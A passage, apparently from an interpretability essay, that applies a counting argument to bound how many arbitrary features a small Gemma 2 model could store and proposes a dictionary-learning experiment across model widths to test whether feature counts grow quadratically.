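A high count could in principle show that the limit doesn't apply as expected. The smallest Gemma 2 model has about 2.6 billion parameters, which can hold at most 42 billion bits at 16 bits each. If an arbitrary AND of two features takes 52 bits, as calculated earlier, that is enough for 800 million of them. If someone found several billion features in this model, the theorem would still hold, because it is a counting argument. The features would have to take fewer than 52 bits each, probably because many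 were regular combinations or several latents described the same feature. To rule out these explanations, one would have to show that the features were arbitrary and independent, which no dictionary method currently does.

Testing the estimate looks more practical. One could train models with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on the same text, with the same number of layers, and then train dictionaries of increasing size on each model, up to four times the square of its width. The largest dictionary would have about 17 million latents, half as many as Anthropic's largest in 2024. At each dictionary size, one would count the latents that are absent from smaller dictionaries and that affect predictions more than latents from a nearly random dictionary do.

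If these counts levelled off, and the level rose about fourfold with each doubling of the width, that would be good evidence for quadratic growth. A twofold rise would suggest that the number of features is proportional to the number of neurons or dimensions. The quadratic estimate would then be wrong for trained models, even though their weights could store more. If the counts levelled off at the same point for all three widths, the most likely cause would be the dictionaries' training text, which may contain too few examples of rarer features. Repeating the test with more text would show whether the level changes.

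Even fourfold growth would fit a law based on the number of parameters just as well as one based on the width. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare a wide, shallow model with a narrow, deep one that has the same number of parameters. They would also need dictionaries for every layer and a way to match up the features that the layers share.
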